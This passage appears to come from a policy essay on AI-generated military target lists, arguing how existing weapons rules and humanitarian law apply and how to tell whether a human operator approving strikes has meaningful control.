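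This is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person intervenes before each strike. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not cover it. Directive 3000.09 would cover the missile, but its exclusion for systems that are not weapons might apply to the software that wrote the list. An army could also argue that 20 seconds allowed an "appropriate" level of judgment in an urgent campaign. The operator would be "involved" in the decision, as Bessent described, but would not have meaningful control, because she cannot tell when the list is wrong.

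Humanitarian law is more useful here than any of the newer texts. It imposes a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, so the operator had to check for longer if that was feasible. She also had to treat anyone whose status was in doubt as a civilian, and an army that knew one name in ten was wrong would find it hard to claim that it had no doubt. But a court would need the records of what she saw and how long she had, and the army holds them.

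A time limit alone would not solve the problem. A sailor defending a ship may have only a few seconds to approve firing at an incoming missile. That can be enough, because the target's speed and course are strong evidence and no civilian object behaves like it. An operator reviewing a list of proposed targets needs more time, access to the underlying evidence and the authority to refuse a strike. Her commanders could test whether she has real control by including known civilians in a practice list.
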